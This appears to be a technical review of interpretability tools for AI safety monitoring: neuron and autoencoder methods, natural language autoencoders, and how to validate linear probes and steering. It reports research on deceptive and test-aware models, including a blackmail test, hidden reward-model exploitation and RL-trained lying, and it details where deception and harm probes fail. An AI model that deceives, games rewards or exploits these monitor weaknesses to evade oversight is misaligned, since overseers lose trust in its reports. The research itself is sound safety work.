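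Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had already fallen because of negative results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Kramár, published such results in 2025 and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that the team's main aim used to be to decompose networks fully into interpretable parts, but that over the past year it has moved towards work that could help safety within about 18 months.

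Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a new "turn-averaged" version. Once trained, sparse autoencoders take little compute to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their computation is simple, which presumably makes them less likely to produce things that aren't in the activation. Researchers can also estimate how one feature affects another or the output, which they can't do with a written description of an activation.

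### Single neurons

The MLP part of each layer already contains candidate features, namely its neurons. Its update to the residual stream is a sum,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = \sum_i a_i(h')\,d_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, a single number that depends on the input, and $d_i$ is a vector that stays the same for every input. Researchers had turned to learned features because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reply that the problem looks smaller if one examines what a neuron adds instead of what sets it off. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated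 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The test was lenient, because the comparison was with random text and a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

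In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons for each kind of harmful text, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them and their contributions to the output. This required no labels or further training. In most cases these neurons beat searches by keyword or by similarity at spotting harmful passages, but a classifier that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. Neurons are therefore useful when someone has named a state but nobody has collected examples of it yet.

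Neurons can also help when researchers have no name for the state they are looking for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had planted. The comparison requires a copy of the original model. Automated descriptions of neurons remain a weak point. For example, the description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, so searching by description would have missed it.

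### Turning an activation into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the list of features with a few short paragraphs of English. They use two further copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error, and researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

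$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and training makes the ones that led to a closer reconstruction more likely. Starting this from an unmodified model produced gibberish, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model reading a given text would probably be attending to. That brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

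The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers tested them on five tasks with known answers, using three Claude models. Performance improved during training on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, for example, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that had read the original text would probably have done well too, so these tests can show that training helps, but not that anyone needs the tool.

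They also checked whether the two copies had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the FVE only a little, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead tests for a hidden code by replacing the reconstructor with one trained independently. If the new reconstructor can't recover the activation from the description, the original pair had developed such a code.

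*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives better evidence that the descriptions add something. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period from either the text or only descriptions of the model's own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, so its activations held information missing from its answers based on the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the method has less to add in a strong model. Mossing also worked on the original paper, so this isn't an outside check.

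Training and running the verbalizer both take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so covering a 1,000-token prompt at a single layer would take about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

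### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Opus 4.6 before release. In the transcript that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The descriptions in four other transcripts also referred early to the language of the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples. A developer who suppressed a "Russian" direction without investigating first would have left the bad data in place. This supports measuring first, although the measurement led to bad training data rather than to a pathway that needed rebuilding.

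In another case, testers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. To check, the researchers traced the effects of sparse autoencoder features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and when the model answered, it relied more on that early result than on the tool's.

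The best-known finding comes from a blackmail test in which the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often the model showed signs of test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each, and had a language model judge whether any description referred to being tested. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgements and agreed with 97% of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under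 1% from ordinary use of claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

One flagged token is enough to flag a transcript. With 50 tokens sampled from each transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, would flag about 5% of harmless transcripts. The low figure for ordinary use suggests that errors were rarer than that, at least on ordinary conversations. As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away, and it tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. The 26% figure is the share of transcripts flagged, not the model's level of confidence. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly, probably because few of the sampled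 tokens fell near the relevant sentences.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, the agent identified this motive 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them. Autoencoders revealed the motive when trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but only the quirks when trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through.

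### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that descriptions often contain plainly false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this independently on the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models. One judge, which saw only the description, answered questions about the source text and tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten options. A second judge checked every claim in the description against the text.

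| Model | Questions answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions tend to get the theme right and the particulars wrong, which is how both halves of the table can be true. For example, one source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming, but the names it included were "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

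The last column probably overstates how many claims about the model are false, since a correct report of an unspoken suspicion would also count as unsupported by the text. But this makes matters worse for an auditor, who can check the invented names against the transcript but can't check the suspicion.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the training objective. A description succeeds if it lets the reconstructor pick out the right activation, and a wrong description can do that as well as a right one. Lek and colleagues show that true information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the best possible reconstruction has the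 same expected squared error as it would with no description.

More training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. In the original study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on some of their tests, such as recognizing a text's historical period, rose early and then declined. Penalizing false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but penalizing them for a short period at the end improved accuracy without much loss elsewhere. Lek and colleagues also report progress with a reward that depends on the whole range of activations a description could fit.

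Until these fixes are better developed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than specific details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Their studies of false claims support both rules, but only for claims about the text. It is unknown whether the rules also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

Even an accurate description shows only that a state can be decoded. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which natural language autoencoders did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. To test whether the described state affects behaviour, researchers can edit the description and steer the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited versions. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente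 and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. A similar edit, from "reward" to "penalty", changed its answers in a toy task, but the underlying behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

### Choosing between these tools and a probe

If researchers can name the state and have labelled examples of it, a probe is usually the right choice. It takes little enough compute to run on every token, and they can measure its false positive rate, which nobody can yet do for a description of a model's unspoken reasoning. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and moving to more complex ones only when those fail. If researchers can name the state but have no examples, it makes sense to ask the model directly or look for suitable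 neurons while someone collects data.

Natural language autoencoders are worth using when a model has done something strange and nobody knows what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means. An activation oracle, a related tool that answers specific questions about an activation, is less suitable at this stage because it can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. For example, it might say yes when a researcher asks whether the model identified the user as Russian. Once a description has suggested a state, though, the researcher can define it, collect examples and train a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe might detect unspoken test awareness too. Some states may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention planted triggers, which simpler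 methods can detect even if the model can't describe them.

A probe is less useful for following a state through training, because its accuracy soon gets close to the maximum. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes for 164 concepts at successive stages of one model's training. Their median accuracy was 0.653 before training began, 0.998 at the first saved stage and 0.999 at the end. A profile built from individual neurons kept changing over the same period. The probes' accuracy would therefore have been almost no help in determining whether retraining had altered a pathway.

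## Checking that a probe measures what it claims to measure

Probes can pick up superficial differences that also appear in held-out examples from the same dataset, so high accuracy on those examples doesn't establish what a probe detects. Several checks can help, and it makes sense to start with the easiest, which doesn't use the model.

### A text-only baseline

Researchers train a baseline classifier on the text alone and compare its score with the probe's. The usual choice is TF-IDF logistic regression, which works from word counts and gives rare words more weight. If the baseline scores about as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence about the model, because the words alone are enough to achieve it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) credits a probe only with its margin over the strongest baseline.

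Probes for sentiment outperform word counts by a large margin. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word counts, which can't handle phrases such as "not bad". The advantage is less clear for other states. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified the correct emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a text classifier, so words could account for about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another.

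A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that it detects harmfulness if wording alone can separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate published lists of harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions, and the probes exceeded 98% accuracy. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often each word or short phrase appears in each class, usually exceeded 95%.

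When a text classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe doesn't necessarily rely on words, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. An operator who only wants to filter requests could use the text classifier instead. But a developer who plans to alter a "harmfulness" direction would not yet have good evidence that it represents harm.

The baseline for a probe should be given all the text that the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. The probes were only slightly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned, and much better afterwards. But the classifier was given only the prompt, so some of the later gain may come from words the model had just written.

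### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to label words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them.

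On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but much of the network's accuracy could have come from memorization. Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

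*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control task, which makes memorization the best strategy by design. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard check, and low selectivity remains a useful warning.

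Many recent papers shuffle all the labels. In the emotion study, this reduced accuracy to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A result well above chance would have pointed to a mistake in the procedure. But full shuffling can't reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut, because it breaks the labels' link to the shortcut as well as to the state.

A better control keeps the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from different positions in a model's reasoning would lead to success. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes outperformed this control by an average of 0.284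 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. The same design works for other shortcuts, such as topic or length, but only if researchers have identified them.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs of inputs differ in the state being measured but keep the wording as similar as possible. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so phrasing had caused much of the problem. Trigger words also contributed, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

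The models may still represent harm. The probes' training data contained no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so the probes weren't trained to tell the two apart. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on this kind of contrast using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. On types of prompt absent from the training data, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on four models, while the best text classifier reached 0.728. Training on matched pairs seems to help a probe detect something beyond vocabulary.

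### Scores taken before an action

An AI agent can send emails or run commands, so a monitor would be most useful if it gave a warning before the agent acted. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested three methods that might do this, each on a different model family, and none proved reliable.

In a Qwen coding model, a direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original (AUROC 1.000). But its score did not cross the threshold in any of 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases in which the model then continued an unsafe course of action.

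In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was given the beginning of an unsafe reply, and probes were trained on the activations at its last token. The probes identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common outcome. When probes trained to predict this behavior in one subject area were tested on another, they were no more accurate than that guess in five of six tests.

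Researchers used directions for emotions to read and steer Gemma 3 27B in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The readings made sense and steering had effects, but those effects looked less specific when the researchers compared them with steering along unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather.

A probe can seem to predict behaviour when it only detects the subject of the prompt. Suppose a model behaves unsafely on 75% of finance prompts and 25% of medical ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Such a probe gives every finance prompt the same high score and every medical prompt the same low one. Its AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counted as half, which is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.375 / 2 = 0.75. Within either subject, the probe is no better than guessing. Shuffling the labels within each subject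 would reveal the problem, because the AUROC would stay at 0.75.

Any such probe is also limited to information in the text so far, because attention in these transformers does not extend to later tokens. Fomin and colleagues compared two runs with the same opening and found that the internal states were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed. If a later message determines whether the model acts badly, an earlier score can at best estimate the risk in the situation.

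Some outcomes do seem predictable. *Goal-Drift Probes* trained linear probes on a small Qwen agent doing multi-step tasks in a simulated environment. The probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, far above baselines that used only the agent's behaviour. Removing information about the step number from the activations left most of the signal intact. An agent that has lost track of its task may be in a distinctive state several steps before it fails, whereas a single harmful action may not be preceded by such a state.

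### Scores below chance

Natarajan and colleagues' default deception probe did worse than guessing on one benchmark. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that when a truth probe does worse than guessing on a model trained to deceive, it doesn't follow that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu used a game in which the prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. It answers in a code of two letters that changes every time, so no letter always stands for the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every evaluated case.

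A truth probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, however, the true value $t$ and the answer the game calls for, $a$, are always the same. The probe could have learned either, and nothing in its training data can distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, $a = 1 - t$, and for any set of scores $s$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(s, a) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}(s, t).$$

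The same probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the expected answer. A score near 0 also means that the activations still carry information related to the truth, since reversing the probe's ranking would make the score nearly perfect. If the activations had lost this information, the score would be near 0.5.

Jayabahu also fitted a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals. It had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all five versions of the experiment in which reinforcement learning had produced near-total deception of rivals. The new probe was trained on about twice as many examples as the earlier one, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. It also needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

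The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, probes on an instructed Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models in that variant deceived reliably. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the low scores in other studies.

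Even so, the result matters for developers who want to measure only after a redesign. If a truth probe's accuracy drops below chance on the new model, they can't tell from the drop alone whether the redesign removed the information or changed what the old score means. Von Klinski and colleagues' formatting test had a similar ambiguity between telling the truth and following instructions.

### New datasets

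A probe that passes these checks on one dataset can still fail on another. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on two lists of harmful requests from sources outside the training data. Accuracy fell from at least 98.8% to between 0% and 43%, and larger models did no better. Because the lists contain only harmful requests, accuracy here is the share caught at a fixed threshold. It can't show whether the probes could no longer rank harmful requests above harmless ones or whether all the scores had shifted.

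Tsatsos provides clearer evidence by testing probes on several kinds of new prompt. Most came from OR-Bench, which contains prompts that its moderation judged toxic and others that sound harmful but that it judged safe. The probes separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.669 to 0.840, only 0.03 to 0.20 above the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the safe prompts that sounded harmful. So the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, even after training on matched pairs. Comparing the toxic prompts only with ordinary instructions would have hidden this weakness, because every probe would have had an AUROC of at least 0.944.

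Probes for lying have similar gaps. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes worked well across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they scored only about 0.55 when a model lied to agree with a user's beliefs, or when the user expected false answers, so a true one counted as the lie.

Lies that a model learned in training are harder to test, because the researcher must know that the model believes something else. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it or just repeat a learned response. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models built to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the hidden beliefs. They then trained 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed the belief. One model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when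 asked. It also used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, which suggests that the belief affected more than its reply to that question.

On these models, the standard deception probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell to 0.52, from 0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold was responsible for part of the failure. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" kept more of its accuracy, at 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours that method. The standard probe also did poorly when they used prompting to produce the gender secret, so the type of lie may matter as much as the training.

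### A new threshold for each setting

To allow a false positive rate of $\alpha$, an operator collects a set $C$ of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the score that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile. The rate then holds only for prompts like those in $C$. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% rate using Dolly, a dataset of tidy, purpose-written instructions, and applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. They then set new thresholds on other real prompts. The table shows the results for linear probes, with the share caught averaged over twelve types of jailbreak.

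| Model | AUROC | False positives on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Caught, Dolly threshold | Caught, new 5% threshold | Caught, new 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

With a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, the probes raised two to four times as many false alarms as intended. Correcting this lowered the detection rate considerably, and limiting false alarms to 1% lowered it much further, even where the AUROC was 0.95. Chance explains some of the excess because the sample was small, but Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. At a 1% limit, a threshold set on 200 prompts would depend on about two of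 them. Thresholds carried over better between two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them.

A probe can also miss many harmful prompts when it is applied to a different dataset. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Mistakes in the code can also inflate a probe's measured performance. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code for the original deception probe set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

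### Later versions of the model

Developers often replace their models, and collecting labels and fitting a new probe each time takes work. Tsatsos tested whether a probe fitted to a base model would still work on its successors. Each of the four base models had two successors, a chat version and a distilled version, which was trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successor. But when Tsatsos applied the old probe unchanged, its AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

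Geometry explains part of this. A linear probe responds only to movement along its own direction. Suppose the two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. If the line between the averages rotates by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's direction, the gap that the probe sees shrinks to $d\cos\theta$, and

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

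For the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930 and the rotation was 35 degrees, so the formula predicts about 0.89 for the old probe, which scored 0.897. On all four distilled models, the old probe kept slightly more of the separation than the formula predicts, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect its output.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as one for prompt length, and found that distillation had rotated them by similar amounts. A large angle is therefore poor evidence that a new model represents harm differently or that the old probe has stopped working, and testing the probe directly is a better check. The results cover only Qwen and Llama models and one distillation recipe. Although AUROC stayed stable, the old probes raised more false alarms after distillation, flagging 38% to 68% of harmless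 prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 29% to 42% before.

Fitting a new probe for each version can also mislead, because a change in the score may come from the fitting. Jayabahu gave one unchanged Llama model 14 system prompts. Truth probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Fixed probes can also do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu moved fixed probes to the variant where the model had to infer the value, one fell to 0.282, though refitted probes eventually reached 1.000. Anyone comparing a model before and after a redesign should report both fixed and refitted scores.

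### Two proposed repairs

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the activations may still contain the relevant information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested this with the role-play probe that scored 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. The researchers found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations varied most. A probe restricted to these components but trained on the underperformance data scored 0.869, so the role-play probe had apparently weighted the wrong components.

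The researchers showed a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and had it rate how likely the contrast between them was to matter for deception in other settings. It gave a high rating to a contrast between denying something and giving details, and a low rating to one between medical and project vocabulary. The researchers kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two runs and retrained the probe on those, still using only role-play data.

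| Test | Original probe | After selection | Selection using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper bound because its components were chosen using labelled examples from the new dataset. Choosing components without those labels closed 78% of the gap on the first test and 25% on the second. A third test left little room for improvement, since the original probe already scored 0.874. All these results come from one layer of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

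Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, get their directions from characters instead. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, then averaged the activations for each character. They used the principal components of these averages as coordinates. The first component cleanly separated deceptive from honest characters, and the default assistant fell near the honest ones. A second set of characters gave the same kind of separation for sycophancy.

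They then described each example by its position on the first three components and trained ordinary probes on those three numbers. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, this improved the AUROC for most combinations of different training and test datasets. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred badly. Some probes became worse on new examples from their own training dataset, which is acceptable if the aim is to cover unfamiliar cases. Mahadik and Skapars tried several families of characters before choosing these, so the choice may partly suit the datasets they used. A probe built this way might also react to honest answers from a shady character, so it is especially important to test it on matched pairs.

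Both methods look useful when labels from the intended setting are unavailable. Neither study tests whether thresholds carry over.

### What a probe report should state

- How the researchers defined the state, who or what labelled the examples, and which similar cases counted as negative.
- The score of the strongest text-only baseline on the same test examples. *Represented but misread* (2026) is a good model, with separate baselines for words, character sequences, surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the model's input embeddings.
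- The result of a control that shuffles labels within each topic, position or other likely shortcut.
- How the researchers chose the layer. *Why2Speak* compares layers using only training data, because picking the best layer on the test set inflates the score.
- Results on matched pairs, including cases where the true answer and the expected answer differ.
- A separate result for each new dataset, with harmless examples that look harmful.
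- The threshold, the data used to set it, and the false positive rate and share caught on traffic like that in the intended setting.
- The exact model version and, for any later version, the scores of both the old probe and a refitted one.
- Whether anyone has tested that the model uses the state, or that changing it changes behaviour.

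## Testing whether a readable state can also be changed

A developer who can read a piece of information from a model's activations cannot always change the model's behaviour by intervening at the same place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* when they edited weights to change stored facts. Researchers have since found that steering activations can fail in a similar way, and they can now partly predict when steering will work.

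### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, which is a form of patching. Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. For example, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, might complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then repeat the noisy run but restore the original activation at one layer and token. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is

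$$\frac{0.5-0.001}{0.923-0.001}\approx 0.54,$$

so the restored activation was enough to recover 54% of the lost probability. In practice, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at once.

The main method for editing facts was ROME, which changes the MLP weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

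ROME's success rate at layer 6 averaged 99%, so there was little variation to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset. Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like causal tracing, for instance by editing the model to restore the true answer after noise was added to the input. Tracing effects still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

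They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If so, causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but an editor needs to know where a change would be effective. The tracing results were still useful because they drew attention to the MLPs at the last token of the subject, where editing works better on average than at other tokens.

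This counts against one version of the claim that measurement must come before redesign. A developer editing facts in GPT-J would have done better to try the edit at several layers and keep the layer that worked best than to trace each fact to its location. Trying the edit is also a measurement, but it measures what a change does rather than where information is stored. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and small models, so they don't settle the question for states such as deception.

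### Separate directions for reading and steering

Even at a fixed layer, a developer has to choose a direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of them:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

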